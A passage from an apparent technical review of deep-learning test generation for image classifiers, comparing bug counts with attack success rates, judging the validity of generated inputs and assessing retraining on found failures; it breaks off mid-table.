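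A reader can't calculate the share of inputs that fail from a bug count without the total number of inputs generated, or the share of seeds that lead to a failure without knowing which seed each failure came from. If the seeds are unknown, the reader can only set limits on their share. For example, if a tool makes ten inputs from each of 100 seeds and finds 125 failures, those failures come from at least 13 seeds and possibly from all 100. An attack success rate can't be converted into a bug count either if the attack stops at the first error, because there may be more errors around the same seed.

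### Counts grow with the budget

If seed i fails with probability qᵢ on each random draw, then n draws per seed give these averages:

number of failures = n · Σ qᵢ

share of seeds with a failure = 1 − (1/N) · Σ (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ

The first grows in proportion to n for as long as the tester continues. The second levels off at the share of seeds that can fail at all. For the first of the two seeds, q is 1/8:

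| Random shifts | 1 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.125 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 12.5% | 73.7% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A tester can therefore get ten times as many bugs from an unchanged classifier by running the tool ten times as long. The share of inputs that fail stays at 12.5% here only because the draws are random. A guided tool tests more inputs near failures it has already found, so the share that fail depends on the tool as well as the network.

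In their BayesWarp experiments, Duan and colleagues gave every tool the same budget of 10,000 changes for each of 100 seeds. Even with equal budgets, the number of failures and the share of seeds that led to a failure can rank networks differently. ADAPT, an older coverage-guided tool, found more failures on the digit classifier LeNet-4 than on LeNet-5 (1,819 versus 1,544), but those failures came from a smaller share of the seeds (21% versus 24%).

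The two measures can also rank tools differently. Duan and colleagues tried versions of BayesWarp with different saliency maps. On LeNet-5, one version found 2,552 failures from 34% of the seed images, and another found 3,656, or 43% more, from 33%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, every version found a failure for all 100 seeds, but the number of failures still differed between versions.

### What the published counts were out of

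DeepXplore's count of thousands of disagreements is closer to a success rate than most bug counts are. The tool moves on to the next seed after the first disagreement, so a single pass can't report more failures than there are seeds. However, each disagreement involves three networks and shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Turning the count into a success rate for one network would require checking that network's answers against the correct labels.

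DeepTest's 6,339 erroneous behaviours are harder to convert into a rate. In a related experiment on coverage, Tian and colleagues turned 1,000 road images into 70,000 by applying seven transformations at ten settings each. If the bug count came from testing each of the three networks on 70,000 images, about 3% of the checks failed. This gives only a rough idea of the scale, because the count also includes errors on other images, such as those with fog and rain.

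The count also depends on how accurate each network was to begin with. DeepTest's tolerance is λ times the network's own average squared error, so a less accurate network gets an easier test. Tian and colleagues measured average squared errors of 0.05 for a network called Rambo and 0.10 for one called Epoch, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. With λ = 5, Rambo can be wrong by up to √0.25 = 0.5, or 12.5°, and Epoch by up to √0.5 ≈ 0.71, or nearly 18°.

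A second filter can hide failures altogether. DeepTest reports failures from a transformation at a given strength only if

|MSE_trans − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

where MSE_trans is the average squared error on the transformed images and ε is a limit that the user sets. The filter is there to exclude changes such as a 30° rotation, after which the correct steering angle may be different. But if light fog made a network steer badly on most images, the average error would rise and the filter could remove all of those failures. A worse network could then end up with fewer reported bugs.

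FuzzInsight has by far the largest count. Vekariya and colleagues collected 1.54 million "corner cases", their name for generated images that a network misclassifies:

| Images | Correctly classified seeds | Corner cases | Corner cases per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9,860 | 163,327 | 17 |
| House numbers | 24,166 | 261,509 | 11 |
| Traffic signs | 12,593 | 190,984 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | 923,289 | 125 |
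| Total | 54,019 | 1,539,109 | 28 |

CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes, supplied 14% of the seeds but 60% of the corner cases, so the total mostly reflects one network.

The corner cases come from 84 fuzzing set-ups that ran for up to 15,000 iterations each. That is at most 1.26 million iterations, fewer than the number of corner cases, so a single iteration can evidently produce several images. Vekariya and colleagues don't give the total number of images generated, so the share that failed is unknown.

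On a second run, the original networks classified 7.1% of the saved house-number corner cases correctly, although the definition of a corner case requires a wrong answer. Rounding the pixel values when saving the images might explain this.

Unlike most testers, Vekariya and colleagues also publish the share of initial seeds that led to a corner case, which they call seed queue utilisation. This share varied greatly with the rule for choosing which image to alter next. On CIFAR-100, it was 10.3% with TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recently stored images, and 99.4% with the team's own rule, which limits how often the fuzzer may return to the same seed.

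The network's ordinary accuracy was 74%, so these figures convert into robust accuracies of 66.4% and 0.4%. The network and the available transformations were the same in both cases. The first figure is so high because TensorFuzz's rule never tried about 90% of the seeds. Anyone who wants a success rate from a fuzzer has to make sure that it works on every seed, as an attack does. (The conversion also assumes that the transformations never change the correct label.)

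Even with a fixed budget, the denominator can be unclear, as it is for BayesWarp's counts. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the best version of the tool found 5,264.6 failures. Duan and colleagues define this measure as the total number of failures, averaged over five runs. But an average of five whole numbers, written with one decimal, always ends in an even digit, and some of their counts end in .1 or .5. The counts are therefore probably averages per seed, which would mean that 53% of the 10,000 changes to each seed caused a failure. If they are instead totals for all 100 seeds, the share is 0.5%.

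Duan and colleagues replaced the tool's Bayesian search with random sampling to measure how much the search contributed. On all six networks, random sampling found exactly 5% as many failures, to the printed decimal. Separate random runs would hardly ever agree so closely, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern. Until someone repeats the experiment, these counts are weak evidence that the search helps.

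### Counting faults instead of failures

The 125 failures from the first seed all have the same cause, and an engineer would call them one bug. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, proposed a way to estimate the number of causes by grouping similar errors:

1. Collect the images that the network misclassifies, from both the training data and the test data.
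2. Describe each image by 512 features from a separate image network, and add the correct label and the wrong one.
3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer, keeping similar images close together.
4. Treat each dense group of images as a cluster, and leave out isolated images as noise.

Each cluster counts as one fault. The group tried several settings for steps 3 and 4, then chose among them using two standard measures of cluster quality and their own inspection of the results.

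Counting faults instead of failures can reverse which of two networks looks worse. LeNet-5 had 9,270 failures on handwritten digits, which formed 85 clusters. A 12-layer network had 2,880 failures on CIFAR-10, which formed 187 clusters. If each cluster counts as one fault, LeNet-5 had about three times as many failures but less than half as many faults.

The choice of measure also affected the group's conclusions about test sets. In early experiments, neither the diversity nor the neuron coverage of a test set correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. When the group counted clusters as faults instead, one measure of diversity correlated with the number of faults, with coefficients of 0.25 to 0.39 across four combinations of network and dataset.

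To check whether the clusters represent real faults, the group retrained two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of a network's ten largest clusters, they added a random 85% of the cluster's images to the original training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this with five random splits and also tested each retrained network on the other clusters. The original networks had misclassified all of these images.

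| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

(The ten separate results for the 12-layer network actually average 64.6%, slightly below the figure that the paper gives.)

Retraining on part of a cluster helps the rest of that cluster more than it helps other clusters, so the clusters group related errors, but each cluster may not have a single cause. Images in a cluster probably share a correct label in most cases, since the label is one of the features used for clustering. If most of them are cats, retraining makes the network more likely to label similar images "cat", which could correct the held-out images even if the original errors had different causes. Retraining on random groups of errors with the same correct and wrong labels would be a useful control.

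The 28% to 30% accuracy on other clusters also needs a control, because it starts at zero and any retraining that changes some answers can only raise it. Retraining on the original data alone would show how much of that accuracy has nothing to do with the chosen cluster. Some held-out images may also have been in the original training data, since 61% of ResNet-20's errors came from there. That would raise accuracy on both the chosen cluster and the others, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

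The number of clusters also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. It is more useful for comparing test sets on one network than as an absolute count of faults.

The method would probably solve the problem of repeated copies among generated failures. The 125 darkened images look alike and have the same labels, so they should fall into one cluster. The method may work less well for adversarial examples, where the change is too small to affect the image's main features. Two images that look different could fall into separate clusters even if the same faint pattern makes the network fail on both.

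A later paper by the same group turns the fault count into a rate. In *DeepGD* (2024), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues select a small test set S from a large collection of images and calculate

fault detection rate = |F_S| / min(|S|, |F|)

where F_S is the set of faults that S reveals and F is the set of faults in the whole collection. Suppose the collection has four faults. Ten images that reveal all four score 4 / min(10, 4) = 100%. Three images that include two failures from the same fault score 1 / min(3, 4) = 33%, even though two-thirds of the images fail.

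Like a success rate, this measure cannot exceed 100%, and repeated failures do not raise it. But someone has to label the entire collection to calculate it. It is also hard to apply to a test generator, which can keep making new images and so has no fixed collection in which to count all the faults.

Duan and colleagues measure variety by counting the different wrong labels, which is simpler because it needs only the network's predictions. But on CIFAR-10 this count can't exceed ten, and BayesWarp's average was close to that limit. ResNet-20's errors on the same dataset formed 177 clusters. CIFAR-10 has only 90 possible pairs of correct and wrong labels, so errors with the same pair must sometimes fall into different clusters. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the count of wrong labels can vary more there.

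This measure also depends on how many failures a tool saves. An attack that saved only one error from each of 100 seeds could reach at most 100 wrong labels, even with a 100% success rate.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attack success rates can also mislead, because a weak attack makes a network look robust. AutoAttack reduces this problem by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and the third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth changes random squares of the image without using gradients, which guards against networks whose gradients are misleading. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. A stronger attack might find more errors, so the resulting robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

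RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare networks under the same rules. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 and allows each pixel to change by at most 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of about 74% under these rules with a network whose ordinary accuracy was about 94%. By the formula above, the attack success rate was about 1 − 74/94, or 21%. The best robust accuracy in 2026 should be at least as high, unless a stronger attack has since lowered the 2024 result. By contrast, when Yan and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with nearly the same limit, PGD alone succeeded on 99.8% of the images.

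Test generators have no common rules like these. Guo and colleagues found that testers evaluate their methods in many ways, and called for standards. When Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp with AutoAttack in 2026, they used only testers' measures and did not report AutoAttack's success rate.

BayesWarp's failure for every CIFAR-10 seed can't be compared with a RobustBench score as a 100% success rate or zero robust accuracy, because BayesWarp may change pixels by more than the 8/255 limit. For a fair comparison, Duan and colleagues would have to measure the largest pixel change in each failure and count the seeds with at least one failure within the limit. This count would give only a lower bound on the success rate, because the tool did not search specifically for small changes.

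### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate does not show how many separate faults a network has. A single fault in one network, such as relying too much on the background, could account for successful attacks on thousands of images, while another network with the same success rate could have dozens of faults.

A success rate also ignores how often a failure would happen in use. In the three-pixel example, the attack succeeds on the first seed if a single brightness shift within 0.4 causes an error. It makes no difference whether 12.5% of the possible shifts do so or only 0.1%. If the real lighting never varied by more than 0.2, this seed would never fail in use at all. To estimate how often the network will fail, a tester needs to know how common each change is:

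failure rate in use = Σ P(change) · P(failure | change)

The share of failing inputs estimates the real-world failure rate only if the tool samples input changes in proportion to how often they occur in practice. TensorFuzz, BayesWarp and other guided tools deliberately sample differently, so a high share of failures from them need not mean that failures will be common.

A success rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Tian and colleagues' steering data give some idea of severity, because the size of the error is known. In one comparison, the transformed images that DeepTest flagged had an average squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for the originals. Since 1 stands for 25° on the steering scale, the typical errors were about 16° and 5°. Whether a 16° error causes a crash depends on the road and on which way the car turns.

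Duan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the classifier failures they report may be confusions between closely related classes. In both a success rate and a bug count, mistaking one dog breed for another counts the same as missing a stop sign. A tester could give more dangerous confusions greater weight, but would have to choose the weights based on what the network is used for.

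## Are the generated failures valid inputs?

A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the input is valid, meaning that the image belongs to the task and its correct label is still the one the tester assumed. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car. Any animal it names will be wrong. The assumed label can also become wrong. If a tool alters a 5 until it looks like a 6 and the network answers 6, the test counts that correct answer as a failure.

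If a test generator changes the correct label of even a few images, many of the failures it reports can be false alarms. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 images, 50 of which no longer match their seed's label, and the network classifies 95% of all images correctly. The network gets about 47.5 of those 50 right, but the tool reports them as failures because the answers differ from the seeds' labels. The network also gets 47.5 of the other 950 wrong, so half of the reported failures are false alarms. If the network is right 99% of the time, the tool reports 49.5 false alarms and only 9.5 real failures, so the share of false alarms rises with the network's accuracy. Riccio and Tonella found a similar pattern in an earlier study, where failures generated for a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those for a low-quality one.

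Attackers usually allow only small changes to an input so that its correct label stays the same. Testers have used such limits too, along with hand-chosen transformations, statistical models of the training images and human judges.

### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the output of five tools. Three are familiar: DeepXplore (in a version that tests a single network), DLFuzz, and the image generator of Dunn and colleagues. The fourth, Sinvad, adds a random number to one entry of a latent code. The fifth, DeepJanus, turns a digit into a vector drawing, moves the drawing's control points, and converts the result back into pixels.

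Each tool made 100 failures from handwritten 5s and 100 from house-number 5s. All except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet pizzas. Two people from a group of 220 on a crowdsourcing site judged each image, either choosing a label or saying that it showed nothing from the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about whether the image belonged to the task. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that people recognised as part of the task. The second is the share of those that kept the assumed label.

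| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Tool of Dunn and colleagues | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable images. Most of Sinvad's house numbers looked like house numbers, but few were still 5s. Multiplying the share of recognisable images by the share that kept their label gives the share of valid failures, which is about 8% for Sinvad's house numbers and 61% for DeepXplore's. If both tools reported the same number of failures, DeepXplore would have about seven times as many valid ones.

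The house-number results need some caution. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, so it seems unlikely to have turned half of the 5s into other digits. People may have misread the blurry photographs, and having them label unaltered house numbers would show how often that happens. The two judges also disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of these images. Both recognised only 296 of the 500, or 59%, while the average in the table is 81%. The lower figure is arguably closer to Riccio and Tonella's definition, which requires that a person can label the image confidently.

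Some of DeepXplore's images were unrecognisable because its brightness change had turned them almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella suggest that such tools should limit each image's total distance from the seed, as attackers already do to keep the seed's label correct.

### Do automatic validators agree with people?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so testers have tried to detect invalid images automatically. A common method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses an image into a latent code and rebuilds it. A VAE trained on the same images as the network under test rebuilds an image well only if it resembles those images, so the tester rejects any image whose reconstruction error is above a threshold.

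The validators differ in how they set the threshold. Dola and colleagues choose the one that best separates the training data from an unrelated dataset, for example images of digits from a dataset of clothing pictures. SelfOracle, a tool designed for self-driving cars, needs only the training images. It fits a curve to their errors and picks the threshold that would reject a chosen share of the images, which Riccio and Tonella set at 0.01%.

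On average, the two validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a rule that accepted everything would have agreed with them on 88%, averaged the same way. The number of bad images caught is a more useful measure. Of the 95 images people rejected, Dola and colleagues' validator also rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of the images they caught were DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, and both validators rejected almost every image of that kind, including 46 that people recognised. Of the 65 images people rejected that did not come from DeepJanus, Dola and colleagues' validator caught ten and SelfOracle none.

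Both validators measure how much an image resembles the training data, which can differ from how a person would judge it. The original digits have a pure black background, so the VAE scores a readable digit as unlike the training data if it has a little grey noise. On ImageNet, by contrast, the training photographs are so varied that the VAEs could rebuild almost anything, and both validators accepted every image, including patchworks from Sinvad that people could not recognise. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

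These results also affect how to interpret an earlier study by Dola and colleagues, who ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, on eight networks that recognize digits and house numbers. Their VAE classified 42% of the tests as invalid on average, including all of DeepConcolic's. The share varied greatly with the type of change. On digits, the VAE flagged over 90% of DeepXplore's tests that covered part of the picture with a rectangle, but under 1% of those that added several small blocks.

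The rejection rate also varied with the validator. The VAE rejected between less than 1% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits, depending on the network under test, while a second generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them. In Riccio and Tonella's study, human judges recognised every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed. The 42% is therefore the share of tests that one particular model classed as unlike its training data, and the share that people would reject could be much lower.

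Their coverage finding is more reliable because it does not depend on whether a person could read the images. In 72% of comparisons, the rejected tests reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones. In one small digit network, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 rejected tests raised this to 81%. A search that rewards coverage may therefore produce inputs less like the training data.

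When Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, the tool produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check the results. A gradient search might fool the VAE just as it can fool a classifier, so this experiment also needs human judges.

### Keeping generated images valid

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, argue that many generative tools must produce meaningless images. They think of the realistic images of each class as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. The surfaces for dogs and cars do not touch. A generator's latent codes, however, form one connected cloud, and a generator that changes its output smoothly has to pass through the gaps between the surfaces.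 Yuan and colleagues use a bound on the share α of images that land on a surface:

α ≤ exp( −(D / 2L) · √(2 log(Kβ)) )

Here K is the number of classes, β is the share of them that the generator covers, and D is the smallest distance between two surfaces. L is the largest factor by which the generator can stretch the distance between two latent codes. If D/2L = 1 and the generator covers every class, at most 12% of its images are valid when there are ten classes, and at most 2.4% when there are 1,000.

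Yuan and colleagues conclude that the share is negligible for a dataset like ImageNet. But if D/2L is 0.1, the limit for 1,000 classes is 69%, so the conclusion depends on the value of D/2L, which the formula doesn't specify. They also report that two earlier tools, one of them Sinvad, produced only patches of colour on real photographs. Riccio and Tonella later gave Sinvad a stronger image generator. Human judges agreed on ten of the resulting ImageNet images and recognised six of them.

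Yuan and colleagues' own tool, DeepWalk, tells the generator which class to draw, which brings K close to 1. It then moves a seed's latent code z in various directions and discards any result for which the picture is too sensitive to the code:

S(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂G(z)ᵢ / ∂zⱼ)²

As the latent code changes, a picture of a standing dog should turn gradually into one of a lying dog. If a tiny step in the code changes the whole picture, the code is probably in a gap. DeepWalk keeps an image only if S(z) is no higher than the highest value among the seeds. This rule removed fewer than 1% of the images, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign of high validity. It could also mean the rule is lenient, since a single unusual seed can raise the threshold for all the others.

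DeepWalk's images scored better than those of four older tools on two standard measures of image quality. Both measures compare whole collections of images, so they can't show whether a particular image kept its label. Despite the word "provably" in the paper's title, people still have to check the labels.

In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues found a simpler kind of invalid input, images with pixel values outside the range 0 to 255. When they relied only on the older tools' own validity checks, 41% to 77% of the images had such values. Removing these images cut DeepHunter's failures on one network from 18,371 to 7,446. Clipping the values solves the problem, but if a tool doesn't clip them, its bug count includes failures on inputs that no image file could contain.

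A generator can also produce more typical images if the tester pulls its latent codes toward their average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this technique, called truncation:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The original code is w, the average code is w̄, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. With ψ = 1 the code doesn't change, and with ψ = 0.6 it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Two people then judged whether each of 25 generated failures per setting was a valid example of the seed's class.

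| Images | Valid at ψ = 1 | Valid at ψ = 0.6 | Valid at ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44% | 80% | 68% |
| Clothing | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68% | 64% |

The improvement on digits is large, from 11 valid images to 20. On CIFAR-10 it is only four images out of 25, which could easily be chance. The judges also knew which class to expect, which may have made them more generous than Riccio and Tonella's judges, who had to choose a digit themselves.

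Truncation makes the valid images less varied. On digits, the average visual difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.424 to 0.383. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each seed, only as far as necessary. On digits, this gave 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 seeds at a fixed ψ of 0.6, and the valid images were more varied than without truncation. The best setting may differ for other kinds of generator, which Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues benchmarked for test generation in 2025.

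Detect, the feature-based tool of Chen and colleagues, allows for changes that alter the correct label. If the changed feature matters for the task, the tool's vision-language model also labels the new image. This is a sensible way to handle the 5 that becomes a 6, but any mistake by the vision-language model becomes a mistake in the oracle.

### When a pixel change alters the correct label

A limit on pixel changes protects the label only if the limit is small enough. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image completely grey, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the range. Euclidean distance can be small even when the label changes. If whitening six black pixels is enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9, the distance is only √6, or about 2.4.

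Photographs have the same problem at larger distances. Dunn and colleagues mention a pixel change of Euclidean length 22 that alters the label, an example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by Tramèr and colleagues (2020). A change of that length can replace the object if it is concentrated in one place, but it would alter each value by only about 14 of 255 levels if it were spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The length of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much it alters the image's meaning.

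Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two opposite errors. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct label doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. An attack evaluation that assumes a fixed label detects only excessive sensitivity. If the perturbation set includes images whose correct label has changed, the evaluation counts the new label as an error and the old one as a sign of robustness. Adversarial training on such a set would teach the network to be too invariant.

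This is less of a worry at the much smaller limits that researchers normally use on ImageNet. The human judgements of DLFuzz's digits and ImageNet pictures also suggest that slight pixel changes usually preserve the label.

Robustness researchers have also dropped the distance limit. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) and *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song and colleagues, 2018) both search the latent codes of image generators for images that a classifier gets wrong. These attacks have the same validity problem as test generation. Latent-space testing tools such as Sinvad came later.

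### What generative tests found that pixel-limited ones did not

One reason to accept this problem is that generative tests can expose other faults. Dunn and colleagues planted faults in eight networks, including the palace and castle network. For a network that separated alps from volcanoes by colour strength, 94% of the tests that started from an alp and 88% of those that started from a volcano exposed the fault. For wolves on snow and huskies on grass, the figures were 68% and 36%.

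The results depend on what images the generator can produce. One network relied on leaves to tell oranges from lemons. Removing leaves from oranges revealed this fault in 69% of the tests, but adding leaves to lemons revealed it in only 11%, probably because the generator seldom produces lemons with leaves. Dunn and colleagues put the corresponding figure for pixel-limited tests at 0%, but they did not measure it. They inferred it because the permitted changes are too small to see.

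For faults that nobody planted, they used an indirect test. They generated failures for an accurate ImageNet network, EfficientNet-B4, and ran them on two other networks adversarially trained against pixel changes. If generated tests and pixel-change tests exposed the same faults, adversarial training should have helped equally with both.

| Tests made for | Pixel tests classified correctly | Generative tests classified correctly |
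|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 56% and 53% | 27% and 24% |
| ResNet50 | 36% and 32% | 25% and 22% |

Adversarial training seems to have helped less with the generative tests, but wrong labels could explain part of the gap. In Dunn and colleagues' earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of the generated tests kept their label, so even a perfect classifier would score only about 80% on them. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for this raises the EfficientNet-B4 figures to 34% and 30%, still far below those for pixel tests. For ResNet50, the correction removes about half the gap. The adversarially trained networks may also have had trouble with generated pictures in general, and their accuracy on the unaltered seeds would show whether they did.

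### Are unusual inputs out of scope?

Dola and colleagues think testers should leave out inputs that are unlike the training data. A network learns from examples, so nobody can expect it to be accurate where it had none. Developers who must sort through many strange images may also stop using the testing tool. Yuan and colleagues likewise consider failures on broken images less useful.

Others argue that a deployed network will meet unusual inputs anyway. Vekariya and colleagues point to lighting and weather, and Gilmer and colleagues to attackers who can submit any input they like. Dunn and colleagues add that an unrealistic test can still be informative. For example, if a network recognises an artificial-looking palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear, it is relying on the wrong feature.

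Much of this disagreement comes from confusing "unlike the training data" with "without a correct label". DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers were unlike the training photographs, yet people could read 46 of the 76 on which the judges agreed. Someone could paint such a number on a door, and a network that misread it would have failed in a way that matters to users. A completely white image has no correct label, so a network can't misclassify it, but a tester can still check whether the system raises an alarm.

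Dola and colleagues' own proposal needs that second kind of test. They suggest putting a detector in front of the network to reject unfamiliar inputs, then testing the network on familiar inputs and the detector on a wider range. The detector would have to work much better than their validator did in Riccio and Tonella's study. Among the DeepXplore digits that the human judges agreed on, the validator rejected 65 of the 75 readable ones and accepted all 18 unreadable ones.

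## What does retraining on generated failures achieve?

Testers usually present retraining as the way to repair the bugs they report, and nearly all of them say it works. The significance of that claim depends on which images they use to test the retrained network: the original test set, new images from the same transformations, images from other transformations, images from a new gradient attack, or photographs from real use. The published gains range from about one percentage point to 87, and much of that spread comes from the choice of test images.

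### Accuracy on the original test set

Pei and colleagues improved the accuracy of three digit classifiers by up to 3% by adding DeepXplore's inputs to their training data, a result that Yan and colleagues quote. The new images needed no manual labeling because several networks chose the labels by majority vote. Adding the same number of adversarial examples or randomly selected inputs helped less.

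Duan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with BayesWarp and three older tools. They took 1,000 failures from each tool, spread as evenly as possible over seeds and wrong labels, and fine-tuned six networks for ten epochs (passes through the training images). The seeds came from the training set, so the original test set was a fair check. BayesWarp's failures raised accuracy on all six networks, and by more than the other tools' failures did. Judging by the scales of the published charts, the gain was under two percentage points on five networks and under five on the sixth.

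Duan and colleagues think these gains are unlikely to come from data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Every tool supplied the same number of failures, so the amount of data can't explain why BayesWarp did best. But Duan and colleagues did not fine-tune a network on 1,000 randomly altered images, or for ten more epochs on the original data, so the gain over the starting point could come partly from extra training. Some of the networks clearly had room to improve. Before retraining, their LeNet-4 scored 97.50% on digits and their VGG-16 scored 89.43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.65% and 92.80% for the LeNet-4 and VGG-16 that Yang and colleagues used.

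Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that images selected by DeepGD are more useful for retraining than images chosen by other selection methods. As with BayesWarp, the comparison covers only testing methods, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats ordinary augmentation.

### New images from the same transformations

Tian and colleagues retrained the steering network Epoch on its original data plus a random two-thirds of their fog and rain images, and tested it on the remaining third. The table gives the average squared error and, in brackets, the typical error in degrees.

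| Test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 (7.9°) | 0.09 (7.5°) |
| Fog | 0.18 (10.6°) | 0.10 (7.9°) |
| Rain | 0.13 (9.0°) | 0.07 (6.6°) |

After retraining, the network steered about as well in fog as it originally had in clear weather. It steered even better in rain than in clear weather, which is suspicious. The images are frames from driving videos, so a random split can put almost identical frames in the training and test sets. The training images were a random sample of the fog and rain images, whether or not the network had failed on them. The experiment therefore supports augmentation with fog and rain, but gives little evidence about whether training on failures in particular helps.

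Vekariya and colleagues report far larger gains in FuzzInsight. They retrained each network on the corner cases from one coverage measure and tested it on corner cases from others:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.66% | 89.44% | 86.78 |
| House numbers | 7.12% | 68.63% | 61.51 |
| Traffic signs | 1.13% | 77.94% | 76.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% | 85.05 |
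| Average | 2.82% | 80.36% | 77.53 |

The figures in the first column are close to zero by definition, because a corner case is an image the original network got wrong. Almost any other network would do better on these images, even one that is no more robust overall.

To see why, let a be the original network's accuracy on all the images that the fuzzer can make. Retraining corrects a share g of its errors and spoils a share l of its correct answers. The new accuracy on all these images is

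a · (1 − l) + (1 − a) · g

A test on corner cases measures only g. Suppose that a is 90%, g is 80% and l is 10%. Accuracy on corner cases rises from 0% to 80%, but accuracy on all the fuzzer's images falls from 90% to 89%. If l is 1% instead, accuracy on corner cases still rises to 80%, but accuracy on all the images rises to about 97%.

Any retraining that changes the network's answers would produce some of g. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' clustering experiment, retraining on one group of errors also corrected 28% to 30% of the errors in other groups. FuzzInsight's 80% is much higher, so the networks probably learned to cope with fog, blur and the other changes. But the gain of 77.53 points does not measure how much more robust they became.

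The images used to test the retrained network also share their seeds with the images used to retrain it. Every fuzzing run started from the same correctly classified test images, and with one selection rule 99.4% of the CIFAR-100 seeds led to a corner case. A network could be trained on a foggy version of a photograph and then be tested on a blurred version of the same photograph, with the same correct label. It could do well by recognising the photograph, without learning much about blur in general.

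This overlap also weakens the check on ordinary accuracy. Vekariya and colleagues treat the original test set as independent because they did not retrain on it directly, but they did retrain on altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy rose by more than 3.6 points from 74%. Before retraining, the model classified all 7,400 seeds correctly, and training on altered copies would help to keep them correct. It misclassified the other 2,600 test images, so correcting 14% of those would be enough to produce the whole gain if the seeds stayed correct. On traffic signs, ordinary accuracy fell by two to three points despite the overlap.

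These results depended heavily on the choice of seeds and little on the choice of coverage measure. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on corner cases rose by 84 points with the team's own selection rule, by 77 with DeepHunter's and by only 24 with TensorFuzz's. TensorFuzz's rule used about a tenth of the seeds, and retraining on its corner cases lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by almost 43 points. Vekariya and colleagues reasonably suspect that a network overfits when it sees many versions of a few photographs.

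The experiment does not compare retraining on failures with ordinary augmentation. A tester could apply the same fog, blur and contrast changes to images at random and add the same number of them to the training data, without checking which ones cause errors. The tester could then compare the two retrained networks on altered versions of new photographs, also not selected for errors. If both did equally well, the search for failures would have added nothing to the repair. Augmentation is also fast, whereas fuzzing the CIFAR-100 network took about two hours with the fastest coverage measure and six and a half days with the slowest.

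### Testing each repair on the other side's failures

Yan and colleagues tried both repairs on both kinds of image. They retrained eight networks on coverage-guided tests mixed with the original data, and separately adversarially trained the same networks with PGD. (They name DeepXplore and another tool as the source of the tests when describing the design, but refer to DeepHunter in their results.) The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the change from the original network in brackets. "Coverage" means retraining on coverage-guided tests, and "PGD" means adversarial training.

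| Network | Coverage: unaltered images | Coverage: DeepHunter images | Coverage: PGD attack | PGD: unaltered images | PGD: DeepHunter images | PGD: PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
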